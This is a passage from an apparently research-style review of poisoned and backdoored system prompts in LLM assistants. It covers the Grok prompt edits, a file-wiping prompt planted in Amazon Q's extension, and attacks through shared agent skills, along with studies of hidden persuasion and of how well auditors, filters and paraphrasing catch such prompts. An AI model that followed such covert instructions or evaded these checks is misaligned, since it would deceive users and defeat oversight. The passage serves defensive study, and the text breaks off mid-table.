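The replies about South Africa stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of those already posted. xAI published its statement late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It restored the earlier version of the prompt and said it would publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also quotes the promise of additional checks.

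The altered prompt may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, which Grok then applied to the Holocaust. The evidence for that wording is text that Grok itself produced, so the explanation remains a guess. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

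### Whether an employee can poison his own company's prompt

Research on prompt poisoning usually concerns an outsider who plants a text and a victim who trusts it. An xAI employee, however, is part of the operator, so an employee's change to the system prompt counts as poisoning under only one of the two definitions given earlier.

The broad definition by Li and colleagues covers both Grok edits, but also much ordinary maintenance. In the same week as the February edit, xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on who deserves the death penalty, after it had named Trump. That instruction was also limited to one topic and shielded a powerful man from an unflattering answer, and xAI added it openly. Platformer cites the writer Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude. He found many short additions that appeared to fix particular problems.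 One states that Trump is president, since Claude's training data ended in October 2024, before the election. This instruction covers a single fact and makes Claude's answers more accurate.

Pham and Le's definition requires a false answer to a question that has a true one. The May edit comes close to meeting it, since it led Grok to lend credence to a conspiracy theory, although some replies only called the claim "highly debated". The February question has no agreed answer, so if Grok had left out Musk and Trump, its answer could have been one-sided without being false. The sponsored flights in the experiments by Wu and colleagues raised the same problem.

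The only account of the February editor's motive comes from xAI's Babuschkin, who said the employee was trying to help the company. If so, the edit was a mistake and not an attack. No motive has been reported for the May edit. Platformer noted that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans and had not commented on the incident by the time of publication. That is a reason to ask who made the edit, but it is not evidence of who did. Motive matters more to an employer deciding whether to dismiss someone than to a user who received a worse answer without knowing why.

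Knowing that a prompt change was authorised is no better a guide to what users receive. On Sunday 6 July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces this to Musk's irritation with Grok's answers. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it replied that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, a claim the broadcaster says is correct. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users noticed the new instruction and complained.

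The July instruction works much like the February one, by making Grok rely less on a class of sources, but it covers far more questions. If it made Grok less accurate, users were worse off than in February, although no employee had broken a rule. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" that same week, but the timing alone doesn't show that the line about the media caused it.

The May edit fits the term "poisoning" better than the others do because it violated the operator's own policy and made the answers worse. "Unauthorised edit" is a fairer name for the February change. The July problem came from what the operator wanted, and a better review process would not have prevented it.

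### A wiping command in Amazon's coding assistant, July 2025

One version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension is open-source, so anyone can propose changes on GitHub, but only people with the right permissions should be able to add them to the product. The Italian security site Red Hot Cyber retells the timeline that 404 Media first reported. In late June 2025, a hacker submitted a proposal from a random account with no special access and ended up with administrator rights. He inserted his code on 13 July, and Amazon's developers unknowingly included it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

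AWS, Amazon's cloud division, confirmed in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the weak point was a GitHub token with wider permissions than it needed. A GitHub token is a credential that lets a program act on a code repository.

The hacker's code contained a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code was meant to run when the extension started and give the prompt to Amazon's assistant as a task, rather than change its system prompt. The prompt had no condition, so it would have affected everyone who opened the editor with that version of the extension installed, whatever they were working on. It was also meant to cause actions, whereas the history tutor and the Grok edits concern only answers.

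The code had no effect because it contained a syntax error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of known software flaws, explains that the code executed when the extension launched but could not make a successful call to the assistant. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that Amazon pushed the commands out to users, which is therefore consistent with AWS's statement that the issue had not affected any end users. The often repeated figure of 950,000 counts all installations of the extension, not just those of the bad version.

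According to SC Media, a security news site, the hacker said he had deliberately planted a broken wiper as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. The syntax error is equally consistent with that claim and with an ordinary mistake, but in either case it was the only thing that protected users.

Security researchers alerted AWS, which replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85. 404 Media published its article on the morning of 23 July, and AWS published its bulletin that evening, six days after the bad version went out. The bulletin first said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification", though Amazon had already shipped the modified code. Kevin McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, judged that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, the company had failed the test.

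### A demonstration with shared skills, early 2026

The remaining case is closest to the route a poisoned tutor would take. Moltbot was an AI agent that people ran on their own computers and connected to their messages and other accounts. They shared skills for it on a site called ClawdHub. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly compares the site to an app store for an agent's abilities.

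O'Reilly published an account of three experiments on Moltbot. In the first, he showed that an attacker could get in through any part of a user's agent connected to the public internet and reach whatever the user had entrusted to it, including private Signal messages. In the second, he built an attack that reached Moltbot through a skill on ClawdHub. The skill's author could change its text without a job at the company or a stolen credential.

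This is evidence that criminals could have used this route, but not that they had done so by then. The hand-checked counts of malicious skills in the previous section are better evidence of actual use. Like most of those skills, O'Reilly's demonstrations involved controlling a computer and accessing private data, not producing false answers to chosen questions.

### How people noticed

In all four cases the hostile or unwanted text was written in plain words. The editors don't seem to have used the automated search that Pham and Le describe, and they didn't need it because they already had a way to insert their text. The Grok edits apparently came from people with access to xAI's prompts, the Amazon prompt from an outsider who exploited a badly configured credential, and the skill from an author with the same rights as any other author.

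The published accounts describe no case in which a company's own checks discovered the change. Users found the February line, a newspaper reporter first documented the behaviour in May, and outside researchers warned Amazon. People noticed the two Grok edits because a very large audience was asking a famous chatbot about politics in public, and some of them enjoyed testing its answers about its owner. A similar edit to a history tutor chatbot at one school would probably be harder to notice, because it has no such audience.

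A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each person who receives an altered answer has a probability $r$ of noticing the problem and reporting it, independently of the others. If $n$ people receive such answers, the probability of at least one report is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If $r$ is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 5,000 people receive altered answers, the probability that someone reports it is about 99%. If 30 pupils ask about the South Pole over a year, the probability is about 3%. A careful attacker would keep both $n$ and $r$ low. The May edit had a large $n$ because it affected nearly any question, and a high $r$ because an essay on South Africa in reply to a picture of a dog is hard to overlook.

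### Changes that leave no record

Known cases therefore lean towards famous products, political topics, clumsy edits and prompts that users could read, and they exclude any change that nobody noticed. The Grok cases don't show that altered prompts generally come to light within days, because others may have gone unnoticed for years.

The systems for recording software flaws don't correct for this. The Amazon case has an entry in the public catalogue and a GitHub advisory because a particular version of a program contained bad code. The same systems worked for two flaws in 2026 in software that the Amazon Q plugins rely on. In *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, AWS thanks the security company Wiz for reporting through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the company agree on when to go public, and tells users which version contains the fixes. The Grok edits gave users no version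 number to check and no update to install, and the public learned of them from posts on X.

Even where advisories exist, finding the ones that involve a language model takes work. Shifat and colleagues had to sort 133 software packages by hand, and then classified 100 of the advisories by type of risk. Supply-chain problems, such as compromised components, appeared in 44% and prompt injection in 18%. Misinformation, another of their categories, was not among the three most common.

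Some of the evidence on the Grok cases is no longer on X. Many of the replies about South Africa have disappeared. Babuschkin has deleted his post about leaving prompts unprotected so that users could see them, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who reproduces a screenshot of it. Willison also shows that a later model, Grok 4 Heavy, refused to display its system prompt, and that its answer to a question about this confirmed it had instructions not to. Users who suspected another edit like the one in February could no longer rely on finding it by asking the model for its prompt.

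## Experiments on whether people notice or are swayed by slanted answers

The papers on conditional poisoning measured models' answers but didn't test whether readers believed them. If pupils doubted the history tutor's answer about Scott and looked it up, the attack would do little harm. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave some people an assistant with a hidden slant and others a neutral one, then compared the two groups.

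### Hidden political and manipulative aims

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

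Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used a chatbot that people could question freely. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and added hidden text to each message so that GPT-3.5 Turbo replied as a liberal, a conservative or a neutral assistant. In one task, participants divided a city's remaining funds among four services, discussed the division with the chatbot and then revised it. On average, Democrats who used the conservative version raised veterans' share of the funds by 5.5 percentage points and cut education's by 5.7. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four shifts differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

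The other task was closer to what a pupil does with a tutor. Participants asked about obscure policies, and about 81% began with a plain "What is ...?" question. The slanted versions changed opinions significantly in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, the model's slant matched the side that usually supports the policy, so opinions may have had little room to shift.

When Fisher's team asked whether the model had been biased, 54% of those who had used a slanted version said it probably or definitely had. Choosing at random between the two "yes" and two "no" answers would have given about 50%, so this is weak evidence that people noticed the bias.

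Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People moved to a harmful purchase in 61.4% of cases when the assistant secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead. For personal conflicts, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%.

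Giving the assistant established psychological tactics did not make people choose harmful options more often, so someone writing a poisoned prompt may not need to know anything about persuasion. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant was given only the aim, and 28.9% did when it was also given the tactics. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. No real money was at stake, which may have made participants less careful.

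### Undisclosed advertising

Advertising experiments add real products and, in one case, a real reward. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) reported early on that a chatbot could shift people's preferences without their noticing. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled ones. Participants rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies with none. Even when the chatbot labelled its adverts, 49% of participants noticed none.

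*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the largest of these studies and used the most recent models. Its 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book that they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

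| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

With the search page, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. The instruction to persuade therefore had a much larger effect than the chat format. The five models did not differ significantly, but they had differed widely in the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, where the prompt only encouraged a preference.

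The models rarely invented facts about the sponsored books. The best predictors of a participant choosing a sponsored book were how much the model cast doubt on the other books and how flatly it described them. Participants kept their books at about the same rate in every group, so many of those who chose a sponsored book may have been content with it. Getting a slightly less suitable novel is also much less harmful than forming a false belief about a vaccine.

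### Correct answers before a false one

In all these experiments, the answers were slanted throughout the conversation. Conditional poisoning slants answers only under certain conditions, and Pham and Le argue that a run of correct answers makes a later false one more credible. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this.

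Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model whose system prompt specified which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no such feedback. The table shows the percentage who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

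| Experiment | Confidence beforehand | Feedback | Model right in first four | Right in two | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | 23% | no | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | 95% | yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3 | 95% | no | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4 | 90% | yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |

The model's fifth answer was false for everyone in the third experiment and for about half the participants in the others. In the first experiment, 24 people had four accurate conversations and then heard a false claim, and 96% of them accepted it.

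Without feedback, people who had heard four false answers were about as likely to accept the fifth as people who had heard four true ones, and the difference was not significant. A tutor could therefore mislead pupils who never check its answers, even if its other answers were also wrong. Its accuracy on benign questions matters more for avoiding detection by teachers, reviewers and pupils who do check.

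Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls after errors, and that good answers do little to raise it. In the planned test in their fourth experiment, the rise from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last was not significant. But the model had been defending a true answer in most of those first conversations, which made the starting figure too high. An unplanned comparison that corrected for this found a rise from 74% to 90%. With a different baseline, the rise was not quite significant.

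The third experiment gives Pham and Le's argument more support than that conclusion suggests. People whose model had been right four times were randomly assigned to receive feedback confirming this or no feedback. Of those who got feedback, 67% then gave up a correct answer for the model's false one, compared with 38% of those who got none. With 39 to 61 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A teacher who marks pupils' work might make a poisoned tutor more credible by confirming its good answers, unless the marking covers the target question.

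An advisor's track record seems to matter more when the advisor is a model than when it is a person. In the fourth experiment, some participants got their advice from other participants instead of the model. Having a perfect record rather than a half-right one raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%, but raised the human advisors' rate only from 45% to 51%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

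### An argument and a plain false answer

The model in these conversations was trying to win an argument, which current systems do very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and raised more than three times as much in real charity donations as the canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts were as persuasive as the AI when it had to write at human speed and length.

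A poisoned tutor has no such advantage if it just names Scott without discussing the answer. Jones and colleagues also tested bare statements of the form "The correct answer is ...". Only 17% of people accepted a false one, compared with 42% after a conversation. However, these people had been 95% sure of the right answer. A pupil who asks who first reached the South Pole usually has no answer in mind, and across the four experiments people were easier to talk out of a correct answer when they were less sure of it. The 17% is therefore probably too low for a pupil, but the study didn't test bare statements on questions people were unsure of.

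Two other studies bear on single false facts. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes interviews in which a chatbot asked witnesses to a robbery misleading questions. The chatbot produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, compared with 21.6% for a written survey with misleading questions, and its rate was about the same a week later. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) examined an AI tutor for video lectures whose answers were factually correct 97.6% of the time. No learner pointed out an error in messages to the tutor. The mistakes were few, and the researchers gave no group false answers on purpose, but this setting is the most like the history tutor because people were learning new material from a mostly reliable assistant.

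AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something, so they may give a false answer instead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy.

### Warnings, knowledge and checking

General warnings seem to offer little protection. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but in the second experiment around 90% of those without feedback still accepted its last answer. Every participant saw the warning, so its effect is unknown.

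Salvi and colleagues tested a much more specific warning. They told some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they labeled each of those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels. The difference was not significant, though the figures are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. A marketplace could not label the false answer in a poisoned prompt without first finding it.

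People who notice a slant may still be swayed by it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who called the model biased changed their views about as much as those who did not, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were less affected in some comparisons, but the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so something else about these people may explain the result.

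*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in chatbots lowered people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and raised it when the chatbot was right. A pupil who distrusted everything the history tutor wrote would avoid the error about Scott but also reject many correct answers.

Feedback gave the clearest protection in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, cutting the success of the always-wrong model from 48% to 21% in the third. But a poisoned tutor is rarely wrong, so feedback helps only if it covers the target question. Even people who notice errors may not suspect the prompt. Participants whose model had been wrong four times rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations.

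### What a direct test would measure

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that research on prompting has concentrated on the prompts users write and neglected those that others impose on them. In the book experiment, a hidden instruction shaped the advice, as one could for someone using a hosted assistant with a dishonest maker. The sequence of answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues is closer to that in conditional poisoning. People did not pick the assistant themselves in either case, whereas someone who downloads a prompt has chosen it, perhaps because of good reviews, and may trust it more as a result.

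The number of people a poisoned prompt misleads can be estimated as

$$N \times q \times a \times (b_1 - b_0)$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $q$ the share who ask the target question, and $a$ the share of those who get the false answer. The last term is the effect on belief: $b_1$ is the share who believe the falsehood after reading it, and $b_0$ the share who would believe it after using an honest tutor. If 1,000 pupils use the tutor, 3% ask about the South Pole, 90% of those get the false answer and it raises belief by 60 percentage points, about 16 pupils are misled. These figures are only illustrative. The attack papers estimate $a$, but nobody has measured $b_1 - b_0$ for a poisoned prompt.

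To test whether learners notice a slanted answer or are swayed by it, an experiment could randomly give them an honest or a poisoned tutor for several lessons on a subject new to them. A worksheet would lead everyone to ask the question that the poisoned tutor slants, early for some and after many correct answers for others. Learners would not guess the answer beforehand, since they might then defend their guess. They would take a test without the tutor right after the lessons and again a week later, to show what they believed. The researchers would also record who looked the answer up and ask everyone whether any answer had seemed wrong. The honest group's replies would show how often people suspect a sound tutor.

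Such a study would not need to be large. If 60% of learners believed the false answer when it came early and 75% when it came late, about 150 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could use a harmless falsehood, which they would correct at the end. They would need to test prompts with stated conditions and prompts with unstated ones, because a tutor with an unstated condition may change its answer when a learner rewords the question.

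## How well poisoned prompts can be detected or cleaned

Pupils using a history tutor with a poisoned prompt are unlikely to notice its one false answer, so detection depends mostly on whoever checks the prompt before pupils use the tutor. A marketplace or school can ask the tutor test questions, have another model read the prompt, or rewrite the prompt to try to disable any hidden effect.

### Spot checks

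Simple arithmetic shows how much test questions can achieve. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary questions that the tutor answers wrongly because of the poison. If a tester asks $N$ randomly chosen questions, the probability that none of them reveals the poison is

$$(1-p)^N$$

Suppose that the average pupil asks the tutor 300 questions, and that 3% of pupils ask once who first reached the South Pole. Then $p$ is one in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 random questions all miss the poison is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. To find it with 95% probability, the tester needs about 30,000 questions ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9999$).

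A tester who guesses the topic does far better. If the tutor wrongly names Scott in half of the possible phrasings, the probability that ten phrasings all get the right answer is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Detection therefore depends largely on how predictable the attacker's aims are. A tester could list 500 questions about elections, vaccines and large companies and ask each in ten phrasings, for a total of 5,000 tests. No list could cover every fact that a history tutor might get wrong, though few attackers would have a reason to lie about most of them.

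Both calculations are optimistic. The first assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what pupils ask, and the second assumes that each phrasing fails independently of the others. Testers tend to write short, tidy questions, so if the poison worked mainly on questions worded the way pupils word them, testing ten tidy phrasings would prove little.

The calculations also assume that the tutor always gives the false answer to the target question and that the tester always recognises it as false. If the tutor gives it 90% of the time and the tester spots half of the false answers, the tester needs about 67,000 questions instead of 30,000. An answer key lets the tester spot false answers in a quiz, but no key exists for questions such as which book to buy.

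Even a tester who recognises every error may not suspect the prompt. A model that gets 95% of its answers right will make about 1,500 ordinary mistakes in 30,000 questions. The poison adds about three more, so the answer about Scott would not stand out.

### Asking a model to read the prompt

If the prompt states its condition in words, reading it is much cheaper than searching for the right question. Zhang and colleagues took 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and added the same backdoor instruction to each, which told the assistant to refuse any input containing a trigger word. They then asked four models to tell the altered prompts from the originals. In one version of the test, the model judged the intent of the whole prompt. In the other, it looked for any single sentence that tried to manipulate the output under certain conditions. The figures are percentages:

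| Model | Detected, whole prompt | False alarms, whole prompt | Detected, sentence by sentence | False alarms, sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.1 | 47.0 | 69.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral | 52.5 | 21.7 | 72.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 25.3 | 100 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 25.3 | 100 | 7.7 |

The narrower task produced more detections and fewer false alarms with every model. A separate trial suggests why. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe the intention of a 1,084-word prompt containing a backdoor instruction, it answered that the prompt promoted an AI company, which was a fair summary of nearly all the text.

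The two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look because every altered prompt contained the same sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find that sentence in 198 different settings, but the test didn't measure how well they would find other sentences. The researchers call the whole-prompt test an upper bound, since it assumes that the platform already knows the instruction and that attackers reuse it. The false alarms probably come partly from honest conditional instructions, such as a shop's rule about sending refund questions to a human.

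In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, prompts from earlier attacks along with clean versions and asked for a one-word verdict on each. GPT-5.4 detected every prompt based on Zhang and colleagues' attacks, whether the trigger was a word, a sentence form or a topic. It missed 20% of the prompts from BadChain and DarkMind, two attacks that corrupt a model's step-by-step reasoning, which the team tested on arithmetic. It raised no false alarms. But the team repeated each test only five times, so the 20% may be one miss in five, and a model with a fairly high false-alarm rate could raise none in so few trials.

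Chen and colleagues also tried a check that needs no access to the prompt. They set up each prompt as a custom GPT and asked the assistant whether it showed signs of a backdoor. This always exposed Zhang and colleagues' instructions but missed BadChain and DarkMind 40% of the time. A user could run this check. It can work because the assistant has its system prompt in its context when it answers, but the result depends on how honestly it reports its maker's instructions, which the maker has often told it to keep confidential.

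Prompts refined automatically by the team's program, ARIA, evaded both kinds of audit far more often, and the four auditing models missed 60% to 100% of them. How well an auditor detects published prompts therefore poorly predicts how well it will detect new ones.

Prompts with an unstated condition contain even less for a reader to notice. Pham and Le tested theirs with four checks: GPT-5 as a general judge, GPT-5 as a grammar checker, and two content filters, Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure service. Each check flagged fewer than 7% of them. By contrast, GPT-5 caught about 81% of the mostly gibberish prompts made with ECLIPSE, the adapted jailbreaking method.

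The content filters were unlikely to work because they detect things like violence and instructions for crimes, which a prompt for answering quiz questions doesn't contain. The grammar result is stranger. The poisoned prompts printed in the paper have misspellings and misused words that any spelling checker would mark, so the check must have allowed a fair number of errors.

Pham and Le defend that tolerance on the grounds that benign prompts contain errors too. They quote nine errors from the system prompts of three commercial products, Poke, Qoder and Trae. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often. Some of the poisoned prompts have several errors in one sentence, so a filter that counted errors per hundred words, which the paper doesn't test, might separate poisoned prompts from benign ones better than a filter that rejected any prompt with an error.

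It also reports no false-alarm rates for the four checks, so the 7% is hard to interpret. A filter that flagged 7% of poisoned prompts would be worthless if it also flagged 7% of unpoisoned ones, but useful to a large marketplace if it flagged only 0.01% of them.

The abstract of *PARASITE* also says that the prompts evade perplexity filters, but none of the four checks is a perplexity filter. The paper supports this claim by arguing that the prompts share little wording with the target question. That explains why a search for similar wording would fail, but it is irrelevant to whether a language model assigns the text a low probability, and misused words should lower that probability. The researchers also ran no study with human readers, so their claim that the prompts are indistinguishable from safe ones is untested.

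### False alarms when poisoned prompts are rare

Suppose that a marketplace holds 100,000 prompts, of which 10 are poisoned, and that its detector catches 80% of poisoned prompts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 8 poisoned prompts and about 1,000 honest ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.8\%$$

The table applies the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured to the same imaginary marketplace.

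| Detector | Poisoned prompts flagged | Honest prompts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 130 |
| GPT-3.5, sentence by sentence | 10 | 5,800 | 1 in 580 |
| GPT-4, sentence by sentence | 10 | 7,700 | 1 in 770 |
| GPT-4, whole prompt | 8 or 9 | 25,300 | 1 in 3,000 |

Zhang and colleagues similarly calculate that if GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 5.8% of the three million custom GPTs, there would be 174,000 false positives. They conclude that the method is impractical.

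That is true if the platform removes whatever the detector flags. If people read the flagged prompts instead, a detector with many false alarms can still make human review practical by reducing how much they have to read. By the earlier estimate, 36 people could read all three million prompts in a working year, so two people could read 5.8% of them. In the example above, the roughly one thousand flagged prompts would take about 24 hours to read, at 357 words each and 250 words a minute.

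Flagging prompts for review works only if the reviewer can tell which flags are correct. A stated condition about the South Pole would stand out to a reviewer looking for it. If the condition is unstated, the reviewer sees a slightly clumsy prompt for a history tutor and has no more reason to remove it than hundreds of other clumsy prompts.

Running a second detector on the flagged prompts would help if the two detectors made independent mistakes. With the same rates of 80% and 1%, about 6 poisoned prompts and 10 honest ones would remain, so 39% of the flags would be correct. But two language models would probably wrongly flag many of the same honest prompts, such as the one with the refund rule, so the gain would be smaller.

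Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough takes a large test. For half the flags in the example to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 8 honest prompts in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule used for the marketplace surveys, showing this would require testing it on nearly 40,000 honest prompts without a false alarm, about 200 times as many prompts as Zhang and colleagues used.

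These figures assume that one prompt in 10,000 is poisoned, but nobody knows the real rate. If an attacker flooded the site until one prompt in 100 was poisoned, the same detector would flag 800 poisoned prompts and 990 clean ones, so almost half of its flags would be correct. A detector nearly useless for routine screening could therefore work well during a large campaign like the one that planted hundreds of malicious skills in ClawHub.

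### Rewriting the prompt

A marketplace might be able to disable poisoned prompts it can't detect by having another model rewrite every prompt. An unstated condition depends on the prompt's exact wording, so rewriting could break the effect even if no one knows the target question. Pham and Le tested two strengths of rewriting with GPT-4o-mini. Polishing corrects spelling, grammar and awkward phrasing. Paraphrasing changes the wording and sentence structure while keeping every instruction.

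They applied both to prompts that push a model towards a false answer chosen by the attacker. The table shows how closely Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the target questions matched the attacker's answers, so a lower score is better for the defender.

| System prompt | Target F1, two options | Target F1, free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary hand-written prompt | 41.5 | 58.6 |
| Poisoned | 73.0 | 62.2 |
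| Poisoned, then paraphrased | 64.3 | 58.4 |

When the model chose between two options, the poison raised the score by about 22 points over no prompt, and 13 of those points remained after paraphrasing. Polishing reduced the effect even less on DeepSeek, where the two-option score fell from 58.9 to 55.8, compared with 39.4 for no prompt.

For free answers, however, the format closest to a pupil's conversation, the results do not support the claim that the attack survives paraphrasing. *PARASITE* cites the poisoned prompt's score of 58.4 after paraphrasing as evidence that it does, but the harmless hand-written prompt scored 58.6. The paraphrased prompt therefore led to the attacker's answer no more often than an honest prompt did. Since the poison had added only 3.6 points before paraphrasing, the result is also little evidence that paraphrasing works as a defence.

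The effect persists after polishing, which seems to conflict with the researchers' finding that the attack collapses if the search isn't allowed to use misspellings. The two results are compatible if misspellings mainly help the search find an effective prompt, whose other wording changes then work without them. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and doubts about the reported score of 67.9 weaken the comparison.

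Rewriting the poisoned prompt lowered Qwen2.5's benign score on free answers from 41.6 to 21.7 after polishing and 22.8 after paraphrasing. The ordinary hand-written prompt scored 37.3. Pham and Le conclude that there is a trade-off between thorough cleaning and usefulness.

However, they measured this drop in benign score only on poisoned prompts. A marketplace would polish every prompt, and nearly all would be unpoisoned, so it would need to know how much polishing harms those prompts. The paper gives no figure for this. Correcting the grammar of an unpoisoned prompt ought to change its results very little. If so, a large drop after polishing, such as a tutor prompt losing half its benign score after a spelling correction, could itself be a warning sign. This would need testing on unpoisoned prompts first, because small models can be sensitive to harmless changes of wording.

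The full results would help settle this, but the table that should contain them is one of the two near-identical tables described earlier, so only the numbers in the paper's text are usable.

Rewriting a prompt does not protect against a condition stated in its text. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to add, remove or soften any instruction when paraphrasing, so its version would still tell the tutor to name Scott.

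### Defences during the conversation

An operator who has to keep using a suspect prompt can try to limit its effect, for example by screening what users type. Zhang and colleagues did this with ONION, a program that looks for words that don't fit their sentence. When the trigger was a meaningless word, ONION detected at least 96% of the texts containing it in three of the five collections, 79% in SST-2 and 25% in the phone messages. When the trigger was a sentence structure, it detected only 10% to 22%. If the trigger is a topic, there is no out-of-place word for ONION to detect.

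Another approach is to tell the model to ignore the backdoor instruction. Zhang and colleagues did this with a sentence before each input, which also told the model to do only the main task. When the trigger was a topic, the attack's average success rate on the models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the defence removed about three quarters of the effect. But when the trigger was a word, GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

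The sentence referred to the backdoor as "Special Instruction", the heading the researchers had given it in their prompt. An operator who knew about the instruction would delete it, so anyone who needed a warning would have to write a vaguer one without knowing what the prompt contained, and it might work less well.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that repeated the original clean prompt in every user message and told the model to follow it strictly. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics problems and system prompts poisoned to make every answer wrong. Accuracy stayed close to zero, as it had without the defence. Adding two correct worked examples to the user's message helped only slightly. Both results fit the instruction hierarchy, in which models give system prompts priority over user messages.

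The reminder was the only defence against injection tested in the experiment, and it suits few real cases. An operator needs a clean copy of the prompt to repeat it, and could use that copy to replace the poisoned prompt instead. The reminder would be useful mainly if someone had changed the prompt without the operator's knowledge. The experiment also does not show how a reminder would affect poison limited to one question.

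Chen and colleagues tested three existing defences on GPT-5.4 against their automatically refined prompts: ONION; PeerGuard, in which models examine one another's reasoning; and Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. The table shows attack success in per cent.

| Task | No defence | ONION | PeerGuard | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
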